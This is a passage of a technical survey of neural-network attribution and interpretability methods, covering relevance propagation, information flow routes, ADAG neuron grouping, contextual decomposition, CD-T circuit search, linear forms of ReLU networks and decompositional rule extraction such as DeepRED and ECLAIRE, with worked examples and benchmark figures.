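This is the LRP formula applied to one connection. In the example network, the flow from x1 through h1 is 1/2 × 2 = 1.

Relevance is conserved across the whole residual stream at one depth, but the scores of all the neurons in a model do not add up to the output, because relevance that passes through a neuron in layer 5 and then one in layer 10 counts towards both scores.

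Because RelP freezes the attention weights, it also doesn't explain why a head attended where it did. AttnLRP, a variant of LRP, doesn't freeze them. It treats attention as a product of weights and values, gives half the relevance to each, and passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the vectors that determined the weights. The softmax step doesn't conserve relevance, because softmax produces positive weights even when all its inputs are zero. As Arras and colleagues note, some of its output therefore behaves like a bias. Jantsch and colleagues treat softmax the same way, giving up exact conservation for a more stable result. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, who freeze the weights, found that their method's improvement over ordinary gradients was smallest for attention outputs, and they suggest choosing the rules there more carefully.

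### Information flow routes

All these methods assign a number to every unit, most of which will be close to zero. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, discard small contributions during the backward trace. The units in their graph are the vectors in the residual stream, one for each token position after each attention or MLP block. The algorithm is short:

1. Start with the final vector at the position that predicts the next token.
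2. List the vectors that feed directly into it, and compute the importance of each connection.
3. Keep the connections whose importance exceeds a threshold.
4. Repeat from step 2 for every vector at the other end of a kept connection.

The importance of a connection depends on how close the vector it carries is to the sum it joins. If y is the sum and v one of its terms, then

proximity = size of y − size of (v − y), or 0 if this is negative

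where size is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Dividing each proximity by the total gives importances that add up to 1. Suppose y = (3, 1) is the sum of (2, 1) and (1, 0). The proximities are 4 − 1 = 3 and 4 − 3 = 1, so the importances are 0.75 and 0.25. If the terms are instead (4, 1) and (−1, 0), the sum is the same, but the importances are 1 and 0. A component that works against the total, like h2 in the example network, gets no importance at all.

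Ferrando and Voita hold the attention weights fixed and split attention's output into one term per head and position. They treat the MLP block as a single term, so information flow routes show which positions and heads the information passed through but don't explain individual neurons.

For two standard tasks, the routes included most of the heads that earlier work had found by patching, and finding them was about 100 times faster than with patching. Because the method needs no counterfactual inputs, Ferrando and Voita could also apply it to 1,000 ordinary web sentences in Llama 2 7B. For function words such as prepositions, the pattern of important components was regular enough to identify the word's part of speech. The patterns for nouns, verbs and other content words overlapped much more. Heads were important more often in the lower layers than in the upper ones, though the last MLP block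 was again very important.

The threshold makes the result readable, but it drops small contributions even when they add up to a large one. The algorithm also measures each connection's importance only to the next vector. A chain of ten connections with an importance of 0.05 each would pass a threshold of 0.04, although the product of their importances is negligible.

The trace also starts from the final vector rather than a particular logit, so it gives the same result for every possible next word. This may be why information flow routes did badly when Jantsch and colleagues used them to rank input tokens by their importance for the correct answer. They measured how the answer's probability changed when they replaced the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens with zeros, and when they kept only those tokens, then combined the two effects into one score. On a set of factual statements in Llama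 3.1 8B, information flow routes scored −4.3, a random ranking scored 8.6, and their own method scored 28.1. Information flow routes also scored below a random ranking on film reviews, but above one on reading comprehension.

### A comparison of the rules

Arras and colleagues tested which rules trace a model's choice back to the right word. They used about 29,000 natural sentences in which a language model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. Each method explained the difference between the two forms' logits and was expected to pick out the verb's subject, which a grammar parser had identified. The table gives the share of sentences in which the subject was among the two tokens with the highest relevance.

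| | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| LRP, attention weights frozen | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| AttnLRP, attention weights free | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| value × ordinary gradient | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| random | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

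ALTI-Logit splits the logit into contributions from the attention and MLP blocks. It traces the attention contributions back to the input tokens, but not the MLP contributions. Arras and colleagues did not adapt it to BERT, which applies normalisation after each block.

In GPT-2 and Llama, multiplying values by ordinary gradients does little better than guessing. LRP uses the same kind of backward pass with a few quantities frozen and does far better. But the best rule for one model family may not be the best for another. Freezing the attention weights helps in GPT-2 and hurts in BERT and Llama. Arras and colleagues cannot explain this difference, since most components of these models are similar.

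Even the best methods placed only about 40% of the positive relevance on the subject. Much of the rest may be correct, since a model can pick up grammatical number from other words in the sentence. The test assumes that the model relies on the subject, so it measures how well the relevance scores match the grammar, not directly how well they match the network's behavior. Mistakes in the expected answers also affect the results. An earlier version of the benchmark treated the first subject in the sentence as the correct one, even if it belonged to a different verb. On a related measure, correcting this raised ALTI-Logit's score in GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81.

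### Multiplying contributions across a layer

Passing relevance back assumes that contributions through successive blocks can be multiplied. If a token supplies half of an attention head's output and the head supplies a fifth of the layer's output, the token should supply a tenth of the layer's output through that head. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) tested whether such products match a direct measurement over the whole layer. It measured contributions in BERT base on 1,700 newspaper sentences using integrated gradients, which average the slope along a path from a baseline input to the real one.

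Each token in each layer had two lists of contributions, one computed from the products, added up over heads, and the other from the layer as a whole. Each list summed to 1. The average distance between the lists (the square root of the summed squared differences) depended heavily on the baseline for the whole-layer measurement. At best, it was 0.214 with the output token's own embedding as the baseline, 0.769 with a vector of zeros, and 0.784 with a third choice. For scale, moving 15% of the total from one token to another gives a distance of about 0.21, and moving 54% gives about 0.76.

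Suzuki and colleagues warn against comparing the distances across baselines, because the baseline changes what the whole-layer list measures. The large gaps probably arise because the products cover only the route through the attention heads, while the whole-layer measurement also includes the token's own vector, which the residual stream carries forward unchanged. When the output token is the baseline, that vector stays constant and drops out of the comparison.

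Even so, there is a noticeable gap within a single layer in the best case, although both lists conserve the total perfectly. The test covers one small, older model, and integrated gradients differ from LRP, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how far RelP's scores would drift over the 32 layers of a Llama model.

### ADAG

Relevance can also be computed between the inputs and a hidden neuron, which shows how far back in the text the neuron's causes lie. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, used RelP to measure this in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They picked 128 neurons at random from each layer, found the passages in 1,000 web documents that activated each neuron most, and divided each neuron's activation among the preceding tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained the neurons well only in the first three layers. In later layers, a growing share of the contributions came from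 further back.

People usually interpret a neuron by reading passages in which it is active and looking at the nearby words. The ADAG result suggests that this works for the earliest layers but may miss the cause in later ones. A neuron's effects can also be distant. For a given next-token prediction, the layer 0 neuron that contributed most was at an earlier position more than half the time.

These figures leave out the marker at the beginning of every text, which received most of the attribution in later layers. The marker can attend only to itself, so its vectors are the same in every text and it works much like a bias. The result resembles the example network, where the bias of h2 received all the attribution. Leaving the marker out is reasonable for describing what a neuron responds to, but the remaining tokens then account for only a minority of the activation of neurons in later layers.

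The ADAG system uses such contributions to describe neurons automatically. It starts with the neurons whose scores exceed a threshold, which in these experiments was 0.5% of the sum of the top five logits. For each neuron and text, it records how much each input token contributed to the neuron and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token.

The system then groups neurons for which both lists are similar. It computes the similarity of the input lists and of the output lists, sets negative values to zero, and takes the harmonic mean, which is low if either similarity is low. For example, similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 0.18, but an ordinary average of 0.5. Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions therefore end up in different groups. On questions about state capitals, at most 0.1% of the neuron pairs within a group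 had completely opposite effects, compared with 10% to 14% for a standard clustering method. But the groups are not sharply separated, scoring 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64 on a measure of separation with a maximum of 1. A researcher also has to choose the number of groups.

Finally, a language model proposes descriptions of each group's inputs and outputs, a second model predicts the contributions from each description, and ADAG keeps the description that gives the best predictions. On eight groups that researchers had assembled by hand, the automatic descriptions did about as well as a human expert's for inputs (an average correlation of 0.77 against 0.78) and better for outputs (0.81 against 0.65), though the model writing them had the advantage of 20 attempts per description.

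The team checked the groups by intervention, asking the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting a group labelled "capital city first token" to zero made "Texas" the top answer, with 93.4%. Removing the "Dallas Texas" group lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Removing any one of the other 23 groups left "Austin" at 88% or higher. Many of these had labels for other places, such as "Hawaii Hilo".

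A second experiment used a prompt that sometimes leads the model to give dangerous advice about medication. Across more than 150 variants of the prompt, dangerous answers were less common when a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" contributed more. As expected, setting that group to zero raised the rate of dangerous answers from 28% to 88%, but it also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%. Dangerous answers were more common when a group of 23 neurons that responded to the word "ridiculous" contributed more, and doubling that group raised the rate to 90%.

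Two other groups did not follow the pattern. They had larger contributions on the prompts that produced fewer dangerous answers, so removing them should have made such answers more common, but setting either one to zero stopped the dangerous answers completely. ADAG suggests that one of these groups, which is active mainly on the last token before the reply, has to do with following instructions in general. The contributions were useful for finding groups worth testing, but they did not reliably predict the direction of the effect.

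## Carrying input contributions forward through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from one output and finds how much each input contributed to it. A researcher can also start from a chosen set of inputs and follow their contribution forward, which gives their share of every later neuron and output. Scoring each word of a sentence this way takes a separate forward pass per word, and *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) describes the approach as computationally demanding for that reason. LRP scores all the words in one backward pass.

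### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced contextual decomposition for LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and carry a running state from word to word. The method writes every value in the network as a sum of two parts:

value = β + γ

Here β is the part due to the chosen inputs and γ is the rest. At the input, β holds the chosen words and γ holds the others. Each layer turns the two incoming parts into two outgoing parts that add up to the layer's actual output.

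A weighted sum is easy to split, because one can multiply β and γ by the weights separately. LSTMs also multiply values together, as gated neurons do, and a product of two sums has four terms:

(β₁ + γ₁)(β₂ + γ₂) = β₁β₂ + β₁γ₂ + γ₁β₂ + γ₁γ₂

Only β₁β₂ goes to the chosen inputs, and the other three terms go to the remainder. In the earlier gated neuron example, component A contributed 2 to the gate sum and 3 to the linear sum, and B contributed 1 and −1. Choosing A gives 2 × 3 = 6, and choosing B gives 1 × −1 = −1. The mixed terms, 2 × −1 = −2 and 1 × 3 = 3, add up to 1, which belongs to neither component alone. RelP's half rule split that 1 equally, giving A 6.5 and B −0.5.

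Keeping the mixed terms separate lets researchers measure how words combine. Murdoch and colleagues scored each negated phrase as a whole, then subtracted the scores of the negation and of the words it negates. The remainder clearly distinguished phrases like "isn't a bad film" from phrases like "isn't very interesting". In "used to be my favorite", their method rated "my favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative, while four other methods rated "favorite" as neutral or negative. These tests compare the scores with human judgements of sentiment, so they are only indirect evidence about how the network reached its answer.

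### Where the bias goes

Biases and nonlinearities have no obvious split, and the published versions of the method treat them differently. Murdoch and colleagues keep the bias b as a third term until the nonlinearity f, and then compute

new β = ½[f(β + γ + b) − f(γ + b)] + ½[f(β + b) − f(b)]

This is the average of what β adds when the remainder is present and when it is absent, with the bias present in both cases. In *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction*, Godin, Demuynck and colleagues (2018) average over every order in which the three terms could be added, including those where the bias comes later. They then assign the bias's share to the remainder.

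Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, divide the bias before the nonlinearity, in proportion to the sizes of the two parts:

β's share of the bias = |β| / (|β| + |γ|)

Their rule for the ReLU is then simply new β = ReLU(β), and the remainder gets whatever is left of the neuron's activation.

These rules give different answers on input (1,1) of the example network when x1 is the chosen input. The neuron h1 has no bias and an activation of 2, of which x1 gets 1 under every rule. The pre-activation of h2 is 1 + 1 − 1. If the whole bias goes to the remainder before the ReLU, then β = 1 and γ = 1 − 1 = 0. All of h2's activation then goes to x1, and x1's part of the output is 1 − 1 = 0. If the two parts share the bias in proportion, each takes −0.5, so x1 gets 0.5 of h2 and its part of the output is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

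| Treatment of the bias of h2 | x1's part of h2 | x1's part of the output |
|---|---|---|
| all to the remainder, before the ReLU | 1 | 0 |
| third term, averaged over all orders, then to the remainder (Godin and colleagues) | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| third term, always added first (Murdoch and colleagues) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| divided in proportion, before the ReLU (Singh and colleagues) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two parts add up exactly to the output in every row, but the split between them is approximate, as Godin and colleagues say of their own version.

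Removing inputs does not show which rule is right. On (1,1), removing x1 leaves the output at 1, which agrees with the first row. On (1,0), removing x1 turns the output off, and the proportional rule gives x1 the full 1. Sending the bias to the remainder instead gives x1 nothing and credits the 1 to a bias and an input that is off. None of the three papers uses that simplest rule.

The researchers chose their rules mostly by results. Murdoch and colleagues put the bias first because they "saw improvements". Singh and colleagues began with rules like Godin's, but these did badly on deep image networks, where some scores became unrealistically large. Their new rules gave more sensible-looking heat maps but made little difference in smaller networks.

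The simple ReLU rule has a drawback, since ReLU(β) can never be negative. If β is −1 and γ is 3, the chosen inputs lower the neuron's activation from 3 to 2, but the rule assigns them 0 and the remainder 2. If β is 2 and γ is −3, the neuron is off, but the rule assigns the chosen inputs 2 and the remainder −2. In both cases, the two parts still sum to the neuron's activation.

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, point out that β in the original method is not entirely free of interference from the other words, as *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) describes it, because γ appears in the formulas for β. With the proportional rule, for example, x1 gets a score of 1 on input (1,0) and 0.5 on (1,1), although x1 is the same in both. Jin and colleagues instead average the effect of β on each nonlinearity over many contexts sampled from a language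 model. If x2 is 0 and 1 equally often, x1 gets 0.5 on both inputs. Such a score measures a phrase's usual effect, which may differ from its effect in the sentence being explained.

### CD-T

Jin and colleagues had already applied their variant to BERT, without splitting the softmax. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) do split it in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*. Their method, CD-T, uses the proportional rule for biases. They say this keeps a bias from changing the relative sizes of the two parts, but that is true only when both parts have the same sign. For example, parts of 3 and −1 with a bias of 2 become 4.5 and −0.5.

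An attention head's score for an earlier position is the dot product of two vectors, a query from the current position and a key from the earlier one, divided by a constant. The vectors that the head then adds up are called values. CD-T splits each step:

1. Split the queries, keys and values with the rule for weighted sums.
2. Compute β's scores from the β parts of the query and key alone.
3. Apply the softmax to those scores to get β's attention weights.
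4. Multiply β's weights by the β parts of the values to get β's part of the head's output.

At each of the last three steps, the remainder is the actual result minus β's part. Unlike RelP, CD-T therefore includes the chosen component's effect on where a head attended in that component's contribution.

The softmax step can produce odd results because softmax weights always add up to 1. Suppose a head puts weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on two positions, and the chosen component had no influence on the scores. The component's own scores are then both 0, so softmax gives it weights of 0.5 and 0.5. If the component supplied a value of 10 at the second position, CD-T credits it with 5, although it contributed only 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the head's output. The remainder is reduced by 4 to keep the total correct. Hsu and colleagues describe their equations as free of approximation, but this is true only of the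 totals.

To search for circuits, Hsu and colleagues start the split at an attention head instead of at the input. The β part is the difference between the head's output on this text and its average output over a dataset, and γ is the average. The search then works back from the output:

1. Make the model's output the target.
2. For every attention head before the target, carry β and γ forward to the target and compute a relevance score. For the output this is usually the task's own measure of success, computed on β. For internal targets it is the size of β divided by the size of γ.
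3. Divide the scores by the average for the head's layer, and add the highest-scoring heads to the circuit.
4. Remove any of these heads whose removal improves performance on the task.
5. Make the remaining heads the new targets and repeat, until the circuit performs well enough or stops improving.

CD-T combines the two families of methods. It uses decomposition to find candidate heads and intervention to check them, through ablation in step 4 and the stopping rule. This takes seconds, while an established search by patching takes hours.

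One test task is indirect object identification. After "Anna and Tom sat down, and Tom passed the salt to", a model should continue with "Anna". In the first round on GPT-2 small, the method found heads that copy the right name, which earlier researchers had identified by patching, and others that work against the right answer. The score for internal targets has no sign, so it can pick up both kinds.

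In another task, GPT-2 small had to complete a span of years with a later year. With 5.5% of the attention heads active and the rest held at their averages, it was right 98.1% of the time, compared with 99.2% for the full model. A circuit for completing Python documentation in a four-layer model was less convincing, since it contained 31.3% of the heads but was right on only 57% of prompts that the full model always got right. Hsu and colleagues left the MLP blocks intact in every test, so these circuits explain nothing about neurons. They also acknowledge that the method finds circuits but reveals little about what the circuits do.

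### The exact linear form of a ReLU network

Networks built only from weighted sums and ReLUs have an exact alternative. If we know which neurons are on, meaning that their pre-activation is positive, we can replace each ReLU with multiplication by 1 or 0, and the network becomes a single weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, give the formula for any depth. With two hidden layers it is

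output = w D₂ W₁ D₁ W₀ x + constant

where x is the input, W₀, W₁ and w are the weights of successive layers, and each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. The constant is the sum of all the biases after they have passed through the later layers in the same way.

The formula holds for every input that switches the same neurons on. These inputs form a region with flat sides, because each neuron switches on or off where a weighted sum crosses zero. If the inputs of the example network can be any numbers, it has three regions:

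| Region | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 below 0 | off | off | 0 |
| x1 + x2 between 0 and 1 | on | off | x1 + x2 |
| x1 + x2 above 1 | on | on | 1 |

The input (1,1) is in the last region, where both inputs have a weight of zero and the output is the constant 1. LRP gave the same answer at this point, and the linear form extends it to the whole region without any rule for dividing a bias. But like LRP, the linear form doesn't predict the effect of setting both inputs to 0, because (0,0) is outside the region. The input (1,0) is on a border. The formulas on both sides give an output of 1 there, but x1 has a weight of 1 on one side and 0 on the other.

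*Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) recovers some of the detail that cancels out in the full formula. It builds linear models from subsets of the active neurons that lie along connected paths. In the example, the path through h1 gives x1 + x2, and the path through h2 gives −(x1 + x2) plus a constant, so each input's support and opposition are visible. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) turns linear pieces like these into if-then rules.

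The linear form is less useful for describing a whole network because the network can have so many regions. A network with n hidden neurons has 2ⁿ conceivable on-off patterns, though many are impossible. In the example network, h2 is never on while h1 is off. A network by Sudjianto and colleagues with two inputs and six hidden neurons has 22 regions out of 64 conceivable patterns. The possible number of regions grows exponentially with depth and with the number of inputs, but *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) argues that the actual number is much lower than the theoretical maximum.

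They can still be too high to be useful. Sudjianto and colleagues trained networks on four datasets and counted only the regions that contained training data:

| Data | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Training examples | Regions in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a wave of changing frequency | 1 | 160 | 1,600 | 64 |
| two concentric circles | 2 | 160 | 1,600 | 530 |
| Boston house prices | 13 | 40 | about 400 | 155 |
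| credit records | 35 | 160 | about 7,900 | 7,423 |

The network for credit records has nearly one linear formula per person. In 98.2% of its regions, the training data included either a single example or only examples with the same outcome, and Sudjianto and colleagues consider the formulas there unreliable. They suggest merging such regions with similar neighbours. This shortens the description, but it then describes a simplified network, not the original.

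### A linear graph for one prompt

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) extends the linear form to other architectures with ReLUs. Most transformers are out of reach, because the softmax and the smooth nonlinearities of their neurons are curved and have no linear regions. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, settle for a linear description of a transformer on a single prompt. They start from the fact that attention heads and MLP blocks have the same form:

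output = the sum, over all entries, of selection × value

In an MLP block, the entries are neurons, with their activations as selections and their output weights as values. In an attention head, the entries are token positions, with the attention weights as selections and the vectors the head takes from those positions as values. Chen and colleagues fix all selections and normalisation divisors at the numbers recorded on the prompt and leave out the biases. In the resulting graph, every component connects linearly to every later one.

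The UNPACK algorithm traces this graph from the output back to the input. Each component starts with its direct contribution to the logit of the predicted word, measured relative to the average logit. UNPACK divides this credit among the component's entries according to what each one wrote. A neuron passes its credit back in proportion to contributions, as in LRP. An attention head passes back a third of its credit through each of its queries, keys and values, to the components that formed them. The equal split is a convention, like the half rule, but it lets UNPACK identify which of these three routes one head used to influence another.

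LRP adds a small ε to the denominator to limit the size of the shares, while UNPACK keeps the denominator at or above 80% of the sum of the absolute contributions. In the example network on (1,1), h1 and h2 contribute 2 and −1, so the denominator is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 instead of 1. With the bias of h2 left out, x1 and x2 each get 0.21, and more than half of the output of 1 is missing. Without the floor, each would get 0.5. The floor breaks exact conservation, but it made the ranking of tokens more useful on 15 test prompts. Without it, UNPACK's ranking was no better than chance, while any floor from 20% upward worked.

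Chen and colleagues tested the connection strengths by ablation in five Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They removed a component's vector from the input of all later attention blocks, or of all later MLP blocks, and measured the rise in perplexity. Within a layer, the rank correlation between strength and the rise in perplexity averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLP blocks, depending on the model. These correlations may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers tested only about five components per layer and chose them to cover the range of strengths. The test also doesn't evaluate UNPACK's backward pass, which isn't used to calculate the strengths.

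One test of the token scores replaced token embeddings with zeros in GPT-2 small, once from the most relevant token to the least and once in the reverse order. The predicted word's probability was plotted for both orders, and the area between the two curves was 0.085 for UNPACK, 0.066 for AttnLRP and about 0 for a random order. Information flow routes reached 0.084, although they give the same ranking for every possible next word. A good result on this test is therefore weak evidence that a method explains why the model predicted one word rather than another.

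The most informative test used the circuit for indirect object identification, where earlier researchers had used patching to establish which heads feed which, and by which route. For each of three such connections, UNPACK found the expected type of head in at least 95% of cases, with a median rank of 3 or better among all the heads feeding the same head. But this ranking excludes first-layer heads, which otherwise take many of the top places.

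The first-layer heads also received high credit on control prompts in which no name was repeated, while the heads from the known circuit mostly did not. One head that detects repeated names, in the third layer or later, received 4.4% of the credit on the task and 0.2% on the controls. Chen and colleagues conclude that the first layer works much like a bias, contributing to every prediction whether or not the task is present. They could distinguish the first-layer heads from the circuit's heads only by comparing matched prompts, and they had no suitable control for the task with spans of years.

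## Extracting logical rules neuron by neuron

Contributions are numbers, and a person still has to work out from them what a neuron responds to. An older approach, dating from the late 1980s, describes each neuron by a logical rule, such as "on if x1 or x2 is 1". *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) counts 81 methods of this general kind, most designed for networks with at most three hidden layers.

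Researchers still sort these methods by a scheme from a 1995 survey by Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle. "Decompositional" methods find a rule for every hidden and output neuron, then combine the rules until they connect the inputs to the output. "Pedagogical" methods treat the network as a black box, collecting its outputs for many inputs and looking for rules that reproduce them. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, a well-known pedagogical method that queries the network and builds a decision tree from the outputs. A decision tree is a branching series of simple tests, and each path through it is an if-then rule.

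Only decompositional methods explain neurons by earlier neurons. Researchers judge both kinds mainly by fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rules give the same answer as the network, and by the number and length of the rules.

### From neurons to rules

The basic decompositional procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a threshold for each neuron, and call the neuron "on" when its activation is above the threshold.
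2. For each neuron, find the combinations of earlier neurons that turn it on.
3. Take the rule for the output, replace each hidden neuron in it with that neuron's own rule, and repeat until only inputs remain.

In the example network, h1 is on when at least one input is 1, and h2 is on when both are. On the four possible inputs, the output exceeds 0.5 exactly when h1 is on. The rule for the output is therefore "h1", and substituting the rule for h1 gives "x1 or x2".

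This rule is right on all four inputs, but it no longer includes h2. On (1,1), h2 contributes −1 to the output, so removing it would raise the output from 1 to 2. Both values exceed 0.5, so the yes-or-no answer doesn't depend on h2 on any real input. But intervening on h2 can change the answer. Setting h2 to 1 on input (1,0) lowers the output to 0, although h1 is still on.

The method above uses activations recorded on real inputs. Many early methods derived the rules from the weights and assumed that a neuron outputs 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. Under that assumption, the output on (1,1) would be 1 − 1 = 0, and the extracted rule would be "h1 and not h2", which means "exactly one input is 1". This is wrong on (1,1) because h1 outputs 2 there. The assumption was more reasonable for the sigmoid neurons of the time, whose activations are often close to 0 or 1.

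### M-of-N rules

A neuron with 20 on-off inputs has more than a million input combinations, so finding every one that turns it on takes a long time. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, noticed that many of the resulting rules were variations on a single rule. In one of their examples, four rules for a neuron reduce to "at least 3 of B, C, D and not-E". Such M-of-N rules include "and" (all N conditions) and "or" (at least one) as special cases.

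The method groups a neuron's incoming connections by weight and replaces each weight with its group's average. It drops the groups that don't affect whether the neuron switches on, adjusts the biases with a short round of training, and writes the rest as a rule. One neuron in the paper has three connections with a weight of about 6.1 and four with a weight of about 1.1. Suppose it needs a total of 11 to switch on. Two strong connections total 12.2, which is enough, while one strong connection and all four weak ones total only 10.5. The weak connections therefore never affect the result, and the rule is "at least 2 of the 3 strong inputs".

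Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two networks that classify DNA sequences. One recognises promoters, the sites where the copying of a gene begins, and has 228 inputs and about 3,000 connections. The M-of-N rules matched this network on 99% of its training examples and the other network on 93%. An ordinary search for combinations, with the number of rules capped, matched them on only 87% and 86% and produced more than 300 rules for each. These networks were unusually easy to explain because Towell and Shavlik had built them from biologists' rules, so the hidden neurons had known meanings before training.

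The rules were much worse at reproducing the networks' mistakes. When the promoter network was wrong, the M-of-N rules gave the same wrong answer only 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the other network. The rules are therefore of little use for explaining why these networks fail, even though their overall fidelity is high.

### DeepRED and the growth of rule sets

*DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extends an earlier method for networks with one hidden layer to networks with several. It runs the training inputs through the network and records every activation. It then builds a decision tree that uses the last hidden layer's activations to predict the network's output, with tests such as "is neuron 2 above 0.5?". For each test in this tree, it builds another tree that predicts the test's result from the previous layer's activations. It repeats this layer by layer until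 it reaches the inputs, then merges the rules from all the trees.

One of the test networks computes whether an odd number of its eight inputs are 1. It has five hidden layers with 8, 4, 4, 2 and 2 neurons. Given 150 of the 256 possible inputs, DeepRED produced rules that matched the network on all the others. A decision tree trained only on the network's outputs did no better than chance. DeepRED did better because the hidden layers break the problem into smaller ones that a tree can learn from few examples.

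The correct rule set has 128 rules with eight conditions each, one for every input with a positive answer. No shorter set of ordinary if-then rules exists for this function, so the network describes it far more compactly than the rules do.

DeepRED also failed on 65 of 141 runs (46%). Most of these exceeded the 10-gigabyte memory limit, and the rest took more than 24 hours. DeepRED could not extract rules from a handwritten-digit network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of only 10 and 5 neurons until the researchers removed the less important inputs.

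The memory problem comes from the merging step. Suppose a rule has three conditions, and ten rules in the layer below can make each condition true. Substituting them gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 rules, each with more conditions than the original. Merging in the next layer down multiplies the number again. DeepRED deletes contradictory rules and redundant conditions as it goes, but in the worst case the number of rules still grows exponentially with depth.

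### ECLAIRE

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this growth by substituting whole rules rather than single conditions. Their algorithm, ECLAIRE, treats each hidden layer separately:

1. Build a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the layer's activations, and turn it into rules.
2. For each rule, record the training inputs on which all its conditions hold together.
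3. Build a second tree that predicts this directly from the inputs, and add its rules to the final set.

A vote among the rules from all the layers then determines the answer. If ten input rules describe when the three conditions in the earlier example are all true, substitution produces ten rules instead of 1,000. With the tree-building program that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used, the running time grows linearly with the number of layers and at most cubically with the number of training examples.

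The table compares ECLAIRE with an improved version of DeepRED and with a decision tree trained only on the network's predictions. Each cell gives fidelity, the number of rules and the running time on a laptop, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Hidden layers | Black-box tree | DeepRED | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "exclusive or" with 8 irrelevant inputs | 64, 32, 16 | 53%, 1 rule, 0.2 s | 88%, 9,150 rules, 391 s | 91%, 87 rules, 4 s |
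| breast cancer subtype | 128, 16 | 93%, 22 rules, 21 s | 92%, 4,141 rules, 329 s | 95%, 48 rules, 61 s |
| gamma-ray detection | 64, 32, 16 | 85%, 58 rules, 3 s | 81%, 5,143 rules, 708 s | 87%, 396 rules, 58 s |
| particle detection | 128, 64, 32, 16, 8 | 94%, 151 rules, 87 s | 86%, 263 rules, 3,983 s | 95%, 1,485 rules, 2,931 s |
| 26 letters | 128, 64 | 60%, 468 rules, 5 s | 4%, 16,203 rules, 2,849 s | 56%, 1,219 rules, 473 s |

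ECLAIRE had higher fidelity than DeepRED on every task and took less time. DeepRED's results also varied widely between runs, which its averages don't show. On the "exclusive or" task, the standard deviation of its rule count was about 16,000. Many of its rules on that task tested the eight irrelevant inputs, which ECLAIRE's rules rarely did.

ECLAIRE's advantage over the black-box tree is much smaller. Except on "exclusive or", it gained at most about two percentage points, and it did worse on the letters. For particle detection, it used ten times as many rules and took over thirty times as long to gain half a percentage point.

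ECLAIRE is also less decompositional than the older methods. It never explains a neuron in one hidden layer by neurons in another, so its rules don't show how the network computes its answer layer by layer.

### When looking inside helps

Even the large advantage on "exclusive or" may have had little to do with the hidden layers. *CGXplain* (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023) replaced the decision trees with an optimisation method that penalises both wrong predictions and long rule sets. Its black-box version reached 92% fidelity on the same task with fewer than four rules on average. The earlier black-box tree had failed because trees are bad at learning "exclusive or" from few examples, and a better rule learner worked without using the hidden layers.

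Their method, CGX, can directly test how much the hidden layers add. The full version starts from the black-box rules and uses each hidden layer to predict where those rules disagree with the network. It then rewrites the corrections in terms of the inputs and keeps only those that increase fidelity.

No correction helped on "exclusive or", but fidelity rose by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points on the other four tasks. The gain was largest for predicting whether people would repay a loan, where the network's own predictions were right only slightly more than 70% of the time. Hemker and colleagues conclude that hidden layers are more useful on harder tasks. This pattern is tentative, because they tested only five datasets and fidelity on one of them varied by 3.6 points between runs.

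They also point out that rules can match a network's answers without using the same inputs. If two inputs nearly always change together, the network may rely on one and the rules on the other, and fidelity measured on ordinary data can't show whether this has happened. The most important inputs in CGX's rules agreed better than those in ECLAIRE's with standard estimates of which inputs mattered to the network. CGX also gave identical rules each time it explained the same network.

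### Exact rules with NN2Rules

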